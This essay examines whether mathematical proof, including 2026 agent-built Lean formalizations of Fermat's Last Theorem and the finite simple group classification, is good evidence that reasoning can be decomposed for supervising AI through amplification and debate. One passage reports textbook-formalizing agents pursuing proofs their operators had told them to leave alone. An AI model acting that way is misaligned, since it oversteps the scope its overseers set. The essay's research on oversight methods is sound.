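# Is mathematics a fair test of whether reasoning can be broken into parts?

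## What it means for reasoning to decompose

Decomposing a question means splitting it into smaller questions whose answers combine into an answer to the original. This matters in AI safety because several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on it. Whoever trains such a system has to tell good work from bad, and for some work no single person can. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". A supervisor who could break such a task into pieces small enough for a person to do or judge would have a way to evaluate the work. The usual evidence that this can work comes from mathematics, where people have long built and checked very large arguments in small steps.

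Multiplying 12 by 17 can be split into two smaller multiplications, 10 × 17 = 170 and 2 × 17 = 34, whose results add up to 204. Two clerks could each do one without knowing what the result was for or that the other clerk existed. The split works because (a + b) × c = a × c + b × c for all numbers. This law determines the pieces and how to combine them before anyone starts.

Christiano and colleagues work through a more everyday case, comparing two designs for a public transit system. One helper compares how useful the designs are, another compares their total cost, and another looks for risks. Each of these jobs splits again. To compare costs, somebody finds similar projects, estimates what they cost to build, and works out how this one differs. That is still fairly close to what the clerks do. But somebody must also weigh costs now against costs later, which depends partly on interest rates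 and partly on how much the people concerned care about the future, which nobody can look up. And when all the answers are in, somebody must still decide whether a cheap system that serves the outer districts badly is better than an expensive one that serves them well.

This last step, recombination, puts the answers to the parts back together. For 12 × 17 it is an addition, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that for the transit system it takes value judgements about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. They don't need the split to be efficient, though, and the answers to the parts need only help somewhat. If ten copies of an AI model together do 10 per cent better than one copy alone, that is enough for the training method they propose.

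### The factored cognition hypothesis

The general idea is usually called factored cognition, a name that comes from the research organisation Ought. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from what a person can do in fifteen minutes at a computer. That covers a lot, but a newcomer to physics will not get far in that time with a question about broken supersymmetry. The person is then given a hundred assistants, each a fast copy of the person with fifteen minutes of their own. Each assistant also gets a hundred assistants, and so on. Three levels down, the tree holds about a million people. Together they do some 250,000 hours of work, or around 126 years of full-time work, though none of them thinks about anything for more than fifteen minutes.

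The factored cognition hypothesis claims that a tree like that can stand in for one person who studies the subject for years. More exactly, it claims that people can do complex reasoning, or check it, through many small and mostly independent tasks. Independence makes this a stronger claim than the familiar one that organisations can do things individuals can't. In an ordinary organisation, a hundred people might all read the whole file and talk to each other every day, but Ought's contributors "don't know the big picture", which makes the work much harder. Ought accepts this condition because explicit small steps leave a trail of reasoning that people can supervise as it goes along, whereas it expects that they would otherwise have only the final result to go by. Ought presents the hypothesis as something to explore, and asks which tasks would stay out of reach.

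Extending the thought experiment without limit gives HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and a limited time to answer it. They may pass subquestions to copies of themselves, and every copy may do the same. Nobody could build HCH, but it serves as a target. On the hopeful view, a system that gave the same answers as HCH would give the judgement that the person would reach after an enormous amount of careful thought. This requires the hypothesis to hold in nearly its strongest form. Each copy sees only one question and the answers to its subquestions, so adding copies won't help with a problem that requires one person to think about the whole of it for a year.

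Christiano and colleagues' training method, iterated amplification, approaches the same target in stages. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI model. The model is trained to produce those answers without the person, and copies of the improved model help in the next round. The finished model may well learn to treat a problem as a whole, but the answers it learned from were all produced by decomposition. Where a person with several copies of the model does no better than one copy alone, training on the person's answers doesn't improve the model.

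Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, uses the hypothesis differently. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but if both sides play well, that path is the one that decides the question. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question to be settled separately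 for each setting.

The same paper uses a numerical example to show how checking one small piece can settle a large question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half in two, Bob chooses again, and after thirty rounds a single number remains. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and this settles the dispute because a wrong total must contain a wrong part somewhere.

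Debate depends on the hypothesis at this point. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to factored cognition largely because a debate ends by zooming in on one claim that is easy to verify, just as factored cognition ends in tasks that a person can manage. If an answer is wrong but every step in its favour looks fine to a judge who sees only that step, Bob cannot point to an error that the judge will recognise. Later theory has made the favourable case more precise. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a very large class of computational problems, the judge needs to read only a few places in the record of the debate, and doubling the size of the problem adds only a fixed number of places. In the proof, Alice carries out a computation step by step, Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge checks that spot. Computations suit this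 method well because a fixed rule governs every step.

### Checking, executing and discovering

The hypothesis is about doing complex reasoning "or" checking it, which are different tasks. People who argue about decomposition often fail to distinguish three claims: that people can check a finished argument in parts, that they can carry out a known solution in parts, and that they can find a new solution in parts.

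Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show how much these differ. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so none of them divides it exactly. But the new number must have a prime factor, and that factor is missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

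This is easy to check in parts, because a different reader could take each sentence and ask only whether it follows from the ones before. Mathematics is strongest in this respect, and the best-known evidence is the large proofs that software has checked line by line. Irving and colleagues imagine this kind of checking in a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. Alice names a lemma as the first mistake, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one inference so simple that the judge can see whether it follows without understanding half the words. Because Alice has committed to the lemma being the *first* mistake, she can't switch to another when she loses. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they don't claim to know whether real people would judge such inferences well.

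Once a problem has been split, people can carry out the parts without understanding the whole. Take Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, starting from the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13. The product is 30,030, and adding one gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, two primes that were not on the list. One helper can do the multiplication while others try out divisors, and none of them needs to understand the proof or even know that there is one. The experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran also concern execution. They trained a model on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, or working out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. (The shuffle problem can be split by asking about half as many repetitions, twice.) The model learned all five almost as fast as a comparison model trained on the correct answers.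 But every split came from a program that the researchers had written by hand, and they say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems.

Without the proof, someone who has only the question of whether there are infinitely many primes must think to ask how to build a number that no prime on a given list divides. Finding that subquestion is most of the discovery. A tree of helpers with a huge budget might find it, or might use the whole budget on reasonable-looking questions that lead nowhere. HCH and amplification depend heavily on discovery in parts, at least when the problem is new, because the people in them must come up with the subquestions. Debate depends on it less, since the debaters supply the arguments and the judge only checks them. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate, because it could still work where no human could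 think of the right subquestions.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A proof that a hundred readers have checked page by page shows that the finished text can be divided into pages, but its author may have kept the whole problem in mind for years before writing any of it. The search for an answer can also be divisible when checking the answer is not. A hundred people could each suggest a title for a novel after reading one chapter, and one of them might suggest the perfect title, but somebody would have to read the whole novel to recognize it.

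### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Euclid's primes and a city's transit system differ in that one is a crisp task and the other a fuzzy one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes these terms from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and one that looks crisp from outside can involve fuzzy choices throughout, such as how to set up a test or present its results.

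A fuzzy task can still be easy. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses without trouble, so a supervisor can still tell good answers from bad. The worrying tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI alignment research has many of them. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although these were a good part of their 2025 work on supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

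Whether a task is crisp and whether it decomposes are separate questions. Marking a thousand school essays is fuzzy work, but it is easy to split by giving each marker one essay. A chess problem is crisp, since anyone who knows the rules can confirm the solution, but ten people who each look at a few squares of the board are unlikely to find it. Splitting a fuzzy task can be worthwhile even if its parts are not crisp. Bowkis and colleagues expect some parts to stay fuzzy, and hold that decomposition still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

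Mathematical proofs are awkward evidence about whether reasoning in general can be decomposed, because they are precise and divide into steps. When people check a very long proof piece by piece and reach the right verdict, they may have succeeded because they decomposed it, or because every piece had an exact statement and a right answer, and a known rule joined the pieces together. Some pieces of the transit example are like that, but most of the ones that decide the matter aren't. It is therefore unclear how much we can infer from success in mathematics about questions that depend on judgement.

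## The case that mathematics shows reasoning decomposes

An exercise in a linear algebra textbook asks for a proof that no operator T on R⁷ makes T² + T + I nilpotent. Most people can't understand the question, and a judge who knows much less than the debating AI systems would often be in the same position. The proof takes a few lines and splits into seven claims, some of which such a judge could check alone.

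### A proof in seven claims

R⁷ is the set of all lists of seven real numbers, called vectors. We can add two vectors or multiply a vector by a number. An operator T turns each vector into a vector in R⁷, and we get the same result whether we do the addition or multiplication before or after applying T. For example, doubling a vector and then applying T gives the same result as applying T and then doubling. T² means applying T twice, and I leaves every vector as it is. An operator is nilpotent if applying it some fixed number of times turns every vector into zero. An eigenvector of T is a nonzero vector v that T only multiplies by a number λ, called the eigenvalue, so Tv = λv.

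To show that T² + T + I is not nilpotent, it is enough to find one vector that never becomes zero, however often we apply it:

1. T has a real eigenvalue λ, with a nonzero eigenvector v.
2. (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v.
3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. Call this number α. Then α > 0.
5. By claims 2 to 4, (T² + T + I)v = αv, which is nonzero.
6. By claim 5, applying T² + T + I to v k times gives αᵏv, which is nonzero for every k.
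7. By claims 1 to 6, T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

A judge who knows school algebra can check claim 3 by multiplying out the bracket. Claim 4 is no harder, since a square is never negative and α is therefore at least ¾. Claim 6 is nearly as easy, because if one application multiplies v by α, then k applications multiply it by αᵏ, and a power of a positive number is positive. Claim 5 only substitutes one equation into another. For claim 1, the judge has to look up the theorem that every operator on a real space with an odd number of dimensions has an eigenvalue, but doesn't have to know why it is true. For claims 2 and 7, somebody must explain what an eigenvector is and what "nilpotent" means.

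In a debate the judge would have to check only one of the seven claims, whichever the opponent attacked. The debaters can hide more detail by grouping the claims. The top-level claims are then that T has an eigenvector v, that T² + T + I multiplies v by some positive number, and that T² + T + I therefore can't be nilpotent. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on where the positive number comes from, and the formula for α comes up only if the opponent doubts that such a number exists.

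The theorem is false in the plane, R². Let T be a rotation by a third of a full turn. Then for any vector v, the arrows v, Tv and T²v have equal length and point in evenly spaced directions, so they add up to zero. This means T² + T + I is zero, and therefore nilpotent. Suppose a dishonest debater denied this and offered the same seven claims for the plane. The algebra in claim 3 would still be right, and so would every inference from one claim to the next. But the honest debater would point to claim 1, and the judge would look up the theorem it relies on and see that it covers only odd dimensions. The judge could then reject the argument without having to think of the rotation.

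### Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026 several groups showed that the approach in this small exercise also works for arguments that no single person could write out in full. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages. Like any proof for human readers, it skips obvious steps and relies on a large body of earlier work, most of which nobody had put into a form that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents (copies of Anthropic's AI model that can write and test code on their own) supplied the skipped steps and the missing earlier work in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

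The agents' first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Those attempts account for about 7 per cent of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia and elsewhere had built for this kind of collaboration.

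*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. The paper explains that having many agents fill the gaps in a shared set of files works badly, because a change in one place forces the computer to recheck everything that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files get in each other's way. On Prove2Me, an agent may post a proof that uses other statements, including unproved ones. This "proof-sketch" establishes that the theorem (the parent) holds if the statements it uses (its children) do. Each unproved child becomes a separate task, which another agent can take on without loading the parent and may split again. Once every child has a proof, the platform marks the parent as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so work that relies on it stays valid.

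Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Take a cube in n dimensions, which has 2ⁿ corners, and choose more than half of them. At least one chosen corner must then have √n or more chosen neighbours. Huang's proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, whose entries record which corners are neighbours. A matrix describes an operator, so it has eigenvalues too. The main part of the proof divides into three lemmas:

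- Half of this matrix's eigenvalues are √n, and the other half are −√n.
- Deleting rows and the matching columns from a symmetric matrix lowers its largest eigenvalue only within certain limits. Here we delete the corners that we didn't choose, fewer than half, so the largest eigenvalue stays at √n or above.
- Some remaining corner has at least as many remaining neighbours as the largest remaining eigenvalue.

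Together, the lemmas imply the result. The second is a general matrix theorem due to Cauchy, and an agent can prove it without knowing anything about cubes.

The arrangement also kept mistakes local. When one agent working on Huang's theorem relied on a false statement, a second agent disproved it, the first added the missing condition, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof. The day-by-day record in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* has larger examples. On the ninth day an agent found that a statement was false as written, and less than three hours later the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch it belonged to. On the eleventh evening they proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform had marked everything above it as proved, up to and including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof-sketches already fixed how the parts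 combined, so no one had to weigh the answers or write a conclusion.

The platform checks each theorem only against the statements of its children, so the team then rechecked the whole proof. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as a single Lean project and ran two outside checking programs, which accepted the proof. The method does not depend on this platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database.

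### Finite simple groups and a textbook

The classification of finite simple groups is an even stronger example, because people had already produced it in parts. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), no one had ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a gap that took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to close. So mathematicians could divide the work, but they had trouble telling whether the parts formed a complete proof.

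A proof assistant removes that difficulty, because a missing part shows up as a statement without a proof. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized the whole classification in Lean in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines. According to 虎嗅网, the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Knies reports in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* that people needed more than six years to formalize the first major step of the classification alone. Axiom's agents also found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. This supports checking in parts, because experts had relied on that argument for decades before close attention to small steps exposed the flaw.

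*FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate project by researchers in China and Britain, gives some idea of how much work agents can do in parallel. It covers several major theorems on the way to the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes the network behind the last of them, which has 30,298 statements and 186,187 links between them. Its longest chain of dependence runs through 458 statements. The system worked on independent tasks in parallel but made changes that might affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence, a useful gain but a modest one for a network with tens of thousands of nodes.

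Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, split the work most finely. They formalized a graduate algebraic combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages in one week for about $100,000. Their system launched about 30,000 agents, each with a limited task, and produced 130,000 lines of Lean covering all 340 definitions and theorems they had targeted. Some agents translated statements, others wrote proofs, and others reviewed the results. A typical contribution was around a hundred lines long.

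Gloeckle and colleagues had first tried a purer form of decomposition, in which one agent wrote all the definitions and statements and a separate agent then wrote each proof. This worked for a short paper but not for anything much longer than a book chapter. The larger system needed a shared list of open problems and agents to review the whole project, and it still had trouble with concepts that several chapters shared. Agents defined the same kind of object three times in three chapters. They also wrote two conflicting definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a harder notion that the textbook takes five pages to define, and both were wrong. Agents readily proved lemmas that held for a wrong definition. When a lemma was false, they reported counterexamples but didn't trace the problem back to the definition. The researchers interrupted the run several times to have other agents write detailed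 reports on the state of the whole project.

A much smaller team of agents can produce a formalization of similar size. Six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines of Lean. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the books differed and their agents ran on newer models. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that these projects succeeded because the work was cut into more pieces.

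### What the formalizations are evidence for

This is about the best evidence one could get that reasoning can be checked in parts. Nobody needs to understand the 13 million lines to be confident that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. A person has to check that the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses mean what they should, and a program checks the proof.

The evidence that people or AI systems can carry out a known solution in parts is also strong, but the agents were not much like the contributors Ought has in mind, who don't know the big picture. The agents could read the shared plan, search the existing theorems and check one another's statements, and they plainly knew a lot about Wiles's proof. On the fourth day an agent noticed that a lemma another agent had estimated at a few days' work needed a theorem by Kenneth Ribet, one of the deepest parts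 of the argument. On the tenth day an agent took a little over two hours to finish a step that the project had estimated at weeks, mostly because a proof it had written earlier contained the hard part "in disguise". A helper who saw only that step would probably have taken much longer.

Where the agents did work in isolation, they duplicated work. About two in five of the theorem statements in the Fermat proof files repeat word for word a statement from another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication does not make the proof less valid. It can be avoided, but only if somebody organises the sharing of results. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) presents some 7,500 pages of algebraic geometry as a single library whose parts share their foundations.

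The evidence that proofs can be discovered in parts is much weaker, because these projects started from proofs that people had already found. The Fermat agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that Axiom's agents received at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books. Human volunteers had earlier formalized a proof by Peter Scholze in a similar way, with Johan Commelin picking out discrete parts and posting them for others to take on (Quanta Magazine, 2021). In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets the architecture so that people around the world can then "fill the holes".

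Wiles's experience shows how different searching for a proof can be from formalizing one. In 1993 a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap in the first version of his proof. Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, at first alone and then with Taylor, and was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. A helper who had received only a description of the gap would probably not have realised this, because they would not have known about the discarded approach or why Wiles had discarded it. Perhaps a large enough tree of helpers would have found another way, but the formalization projects provide no evidence on that question.

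Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, argues in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalization can now do. He is right about the theorem, which everyone already believed, but he slightly undersells what the agents did. People wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents chose the intermediate statements, and they often had to find an argument where the literature gave only a hint of one. In the classification, Axiom's project produced a new theorem to replace a claim that a published proof had relied on and that has a counterexample. 虎嗅网 reports that the replacement came out of work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and built on a theory of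 Solomon's from 1976. So there was real discovery inside individual parts, once the plan had fixed what each part must deliver and with experts on the whole proof at hand.

In the textbook project, some agents tried to prove results that the book mentions without proof, although Gloeckle and colleagues had told them to leave these alone. One such result was a formula for the number of ways to cover a board with dominoes. The agents started to develop a broad and very incomplete theory around it, which drew resources away from the real targets. Gloeckle and colleagues note that searching for a proof is often considerably harder than translating one. The system that divided the translation well gave little help in deciding which proofs were worth searching for.

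### Results on open problems

AI systems have also solved open problems, but this fills the gap in the evidence only if the work was actually divided into small, independent tasks. If it was, these solutions would count for more than old ones in a new format, because the hypothesis is about finding new solutions. But a model may find a proof in a single long train of thought, in which every step can draw on everything before it. That would show that the model is good at mathematics, but it would not be evidence about trees of helpers. Similarly, Wiles's work on his problem in seclusion is not evidence for teamwork.

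Published accounts usually describe the finished proof better than how it was found. By May 2026, five journals had accepted articles based on proofs from Axiom's system. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes researchers giving the system a problem in ordinary language, which it translates into Lean before developing a proof. That description would fit either a single chain of reasoning or several hundred separate tasks. The form of the proof doesn't show which the system used, because Lean requires small steps however the system found them.

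Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics, and mentions that Claude has often written formal proofs alongside its new results. Claude appears to use these partial proofs to test its ideas as it works, much as it uses numerical simulations. This is some evidence that checking in parts can help with discovery, since a system that learns early that a lemma is false can drop the approach before building on it. But the same system still notices the failure, remembers what it was trying to do and thinks of something else.

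A finished proof can mislead readers about how easily reasoning divides into parts. Axiom's list of results includes a proof by Evan Chen and Ken Ono of three hypotheses that had been open since 2009. Part of it reduces a hard question to whether a certain addition carries a digit. Anyone who has this beautiful decomposition can hand the addition to someone else, but for 17 years the difficulty was, in effect, finding that smaller question. The seven claims about T² + T + I are a simpler example. They are easy to check in any order, but a student who has only the exercise must first think of looking for an eigenvector. The 7 in the exercise may even mislead the student, since it matters only because it is odd.

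A record of the search itself would be better evidence if it showed that separate solvers, each with only a small part of the problem, supplied the ideas, and that the division did more than save time. Ideally, researchers would also compare the results with those of one copy of the model working on the whole problem with the same total budget. None of the 2026 results on open problems described here is supported by such a comparison. Even for formalization, where the task is clearer, Chen and colleagues say they can't yet separate the effect of their platform from that of stronger models.

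### Subquestions in ordinary thinking

Another argument for the view is that all extended thinking, not just mathematics, breaks into parts. On this account, when we can't answer a question in one step, we come up with another question that we can answer, and go on from there. Someone who works out 12 × 17 in their head, for example, starts with an easier problem, 10 × 17.

Choosing a Christmas present for a friend is an example. You could settle for a default, such as sweets or a bottle of wine. If that won't do, you probably start asking yourself questions, such as what would make her happy and what her hobbies are. You think of several things she could use for her hobby, then notice that she would choose better ones herself because she knows far more about it. So you ask what kind of present she *doesn't* know more about than you do. Maybe you could solve a problem she has never bothered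 to deal with, so you ask what she has complained about lately. No rule like the one for multiplication determines these questions or what to do with the answers, but each question is smaller than the original one, and answering it gets you closer to a present.

If people generally think that way, mathematics isn't an exception. Its numbered lines only make visible what happens whenever anyone thinks for more than a moment. This is probably the best reason to expect success in mathematics to carry over to other subjects, and it seems broadly right as a description of thinking.

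It gives less support to a tree of separate helpers, so you can accept all of it and still doubt that HCH would work. You came up with the four questions about the present as you went. You asked what she doesn't know only because the answer about her hobbies had disappointed you, and that question led to the one about her complaints. Four friends could each have taken one question, but only after somebody had worked out the questions, which was most of the thinking.

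## The case that mathematics is unlike other reasoning

Suppose the four friends divide up the questions about the Christmas present. One finds out that the recipient has been complaining about her kettle, and tells the others. The report is accurate and a kettle is a sensible idea, but the recipient's sister gave her a new one last week, and only one of the other friends knows. They buy the wrong present even though nobody has reasoned badly. Euclid's proof can't go wrong in this way. If a number is one more than a multiple of 7, dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of one, whatever the other helpers know.

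People who object that mathematics is poor evidence for decomposition can accept everything about the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. They argue, roughly, that proofs can be broken into parts so well because mathematical statements are exact, each step depends only on things its author can list, and a program can check the result. Questions of policy and ethics mostly lack these advantages, so success with proofs may be weak evidence that reasoning about those questions can be broken into parts too.

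### Aristotle and Toulmin

Aristotle made a version of this objection more than two thousand years ago. In his lectures on ethics, which W. D. Ross translated as *The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle* (1908), he warns his audience not to expect the same precision in every subject. He thinks it as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept merely probable reasoning from a mathematician. The things people call good have exceptions, he argues, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has ruined others. Anyone who reasons about such matters must therefore start from premises that are true only for the most part and accept conclusions of the same kind.

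Chaining true statements about "most" members of a group can produce a contradiction. Most people who ran a marathon last year are adults, and most adults did not run a marathon last year. Two helpers could each easily confirm one of these statements, but whoever chains them together will conclude that most people who ran a marathon last year didn't run one. With "all" in place of "most", the same pattern never fails, so a mathematician can combine other people's results without rechecking them.

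Aristotle also says that people judge well what they know. A young person is therefore a poor student of politics, whose arguments are about the actions of life, because the young have little experience of them. The same concern applies to the helpers in a tree such as HCH. They may be adults with plenty of general experience, but each is new to the case and leaves it after fifteen minutes. This matters less in mathematics, because a reader can confirm that 30,031 is 59 × 509 without knowing what the number is for.

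The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin made a similar argument against the logicians of his day in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). They assumed, he later wrote, that any significant argument can be set out as a rigid deduction like those in Euclid's geometry. Toulmin started instead from the law courts, where a claim, the evidence for it and the interpretation of a statute serve different purposes. Someone who claims that Harry is a British subject may offer as evidence that Harry was born in Bermuda. The evidence supports the claim because of a general rule, which Toulmin calls a warrant, that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. Some warrants let us say "necessarily", but others, like this one, only let us say "presumably" because they have exceptions. Harry's parents may both have been foreigners, or he may since have become an American.

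Toulmin called an argument analytic if checking the support for its warrant already involves checking the conclusion. For example, if somebody has checked that each of Jack's sisters has red hair, and Anne is one of them, then they have already checked that Anne has red hair. He called all other arguments substantial, and thought that logicians had taken the first, untypical kind as the model for the rest. Hamby, in *Toulmin's Analytic Arguments* (2010), objects that the distinction is unclear and that nobody should use it as if Toulmin had established it. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but the objection to decomposition rests only on the observation that many good arguments, like the one about Harry, have exceptions that the person making them may not know about.

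Toulmin was writing about the standards by which people should judge arguments. He didn't say that substantial arguments can't be divided, and his own scheme divides them. In another of his examples, two policemen testify that they timed a driver at 45 miles an hour in a built-up area, and neither needs to know the law to do so. A court case is in some ways a good example of decomposition, although the same judge or jury hears all the evidence before deciding.

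### Wentworth's objection

In 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied this kind of doubt to the supervision of AI in a deliberately one-sided polemic against decomposition. A reader asked whether an ordinary person could find out if an arbitrarily complex mathematical argument was correct by listening to a well-structured debate between superintelligences. The reader wanted to know whether Wentworth thought decomposition simply didn't work, or thought claims about alignment were much harder to split than mathematical ones. The reader guessed that decomposition works for mathematics and that some claims about alignment would split completely. Wentworth answered that he would be a lot more optimistic about mathematics than about "anything touching the real world".

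He accepted that the real world contains good decompositions, such as production lines and nearly any competitive market in interchangeable products. But to use decomposition as the main way of aligning AI, people would have to split the problem of alignment into subproblems, split those in turn, and succeed every time. A single subproblem that they could not split without missing some crucial consideration might defeat the whole scheme. On this view, a long list of problems that people have split successfully doesn't show that decomposition works generally, and one more, even one as large as Fermat's Last Theorem, adds very little.

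This is too strong as stated. If people recognise that a subproblem won't split, they can give it to one person for a month instead of to a hundred people for fifteen minutes. The training method that Christiano and colleagues propose can also tolerate some failures, since it needs a group of copies to do only somewhat better than one copy. The danger is a subproblem that looks as if it splits but doesn't. People divide it up and get a reasonable answer to every part, but the consideration that mattered was in none of the parts. Wentworth's argument is strongest in this case, because nobody would know that the scheme had failed.

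Wentworth's evidence comes from working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but needs a lawyer to write it, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually end up with a much better contract than the two could produce together. He gives no figures for this, though he reports seeing the same thing with software designers and mortgages.

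Another participant in the discussion doubted that experience with companies carries over to a tree of copies. Economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of large organisations to their members wanting different things, and copies of one person would presumably want the same thing. Wentworth replied that he had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who broadly did want the same thing, and that they still had plenty of coordination problems. If he is right, much of the difficulty lies in conveying what one person knows to another, which mathematicians have an unusually good way of doing.

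### Exact statements

In the work on Huang's theorem, one agent could leave the proof of Cauchy's lemma to another because "symmetric matrix" and "eigenvalue" meant exactly the same thing to both. The second agent returned a proof of what the first had asked for.

By contrast, the question of how well a transit system would serve the outer districts has more than one sensible reading. One helper, given the first design, might count the residents who live within ten minutes' walk of a stop. Another, given the second design, might estimate the travel time from the outer districts to the centre. Both answers may be correct, but they won't tell a supervisor which design is better. If each helper returns only a mark out of ten, the supervisor may not even notice the mismatch.

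The supervisor can define the question more carefully, but first they must decide whether a short walk matters more than a fast train, and whether it matters equally to a student and an eighty-year-old. These decisions are among the things they wanted help with. The business owner is in the same position with the lawyer. Until the lawyer asks who should keep the customer list if the partnership ends, the owner may never have thought about it, and so could not have put it in the instructions.

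Everyone understands an exact statement in the same way, but it may still be the wrong statement. The textbook agents' lemmas about a wrong Bender–Knuth involution, for example, were exact. So even in mathematics, somebody must know what a definition is for. But they can apply that knowledge once, when the definition is written, and everyone who uses it afterwards can take it literally.

### Dependencies and exceptions

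A helper also needs to know that nothing outside their own part will affect the answer, and formal mathematics ensures this in two ways. First, a formal proof lists everything that each step depends on. Prove2Me, for example, records the children of every theorem. Second, deduction is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when somebody adds more. A helper who makes a valid step from the listed premises can therefore stop, because no other statement in the project can make that step invalid.

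New information can still show that a premise was false, that a step was never valid, or that a correct lemma is useless. Monotonicity guarantees only that a valid inference stays valid as information is added, which is enough to let readers divide the work of checking a proof. If a hundred readers each confirm that a different step follows from the steps it cites, nobody has to read the whole proof to see whether one finding undermines another.

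The argument about Harry doesn't have this property. A helper who sees only his birth certificate should answer that he is presumably a British subject. A second helper, who sees only his American naturalisation papers, might answer differently. The first helper hasn't made a mistake, because "presumably" was the right word given what they had. But somebody must still combine the two answers and know which one overrides the other.

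One way around this is to turn the exceptions into premises. If Harry was born in Bermuda, at least one of his parents was not a foreigner, and he has not become an American, then he is a British subject. That looks like a deduction, and each premise could go to a different helper. This often works quite well in law, because a statute lists most of the exceptions. But somebody has to know that the list is complete, and the conditions given for Harry would not cover everything in a real law of nationality. Nobody could write a complete list for the claim that a new tram line will revive a run-down district. The line may fail because a factory closes, because rents rise and drive out the people it was meant to help, or because of something that has never happened to a tram line before.

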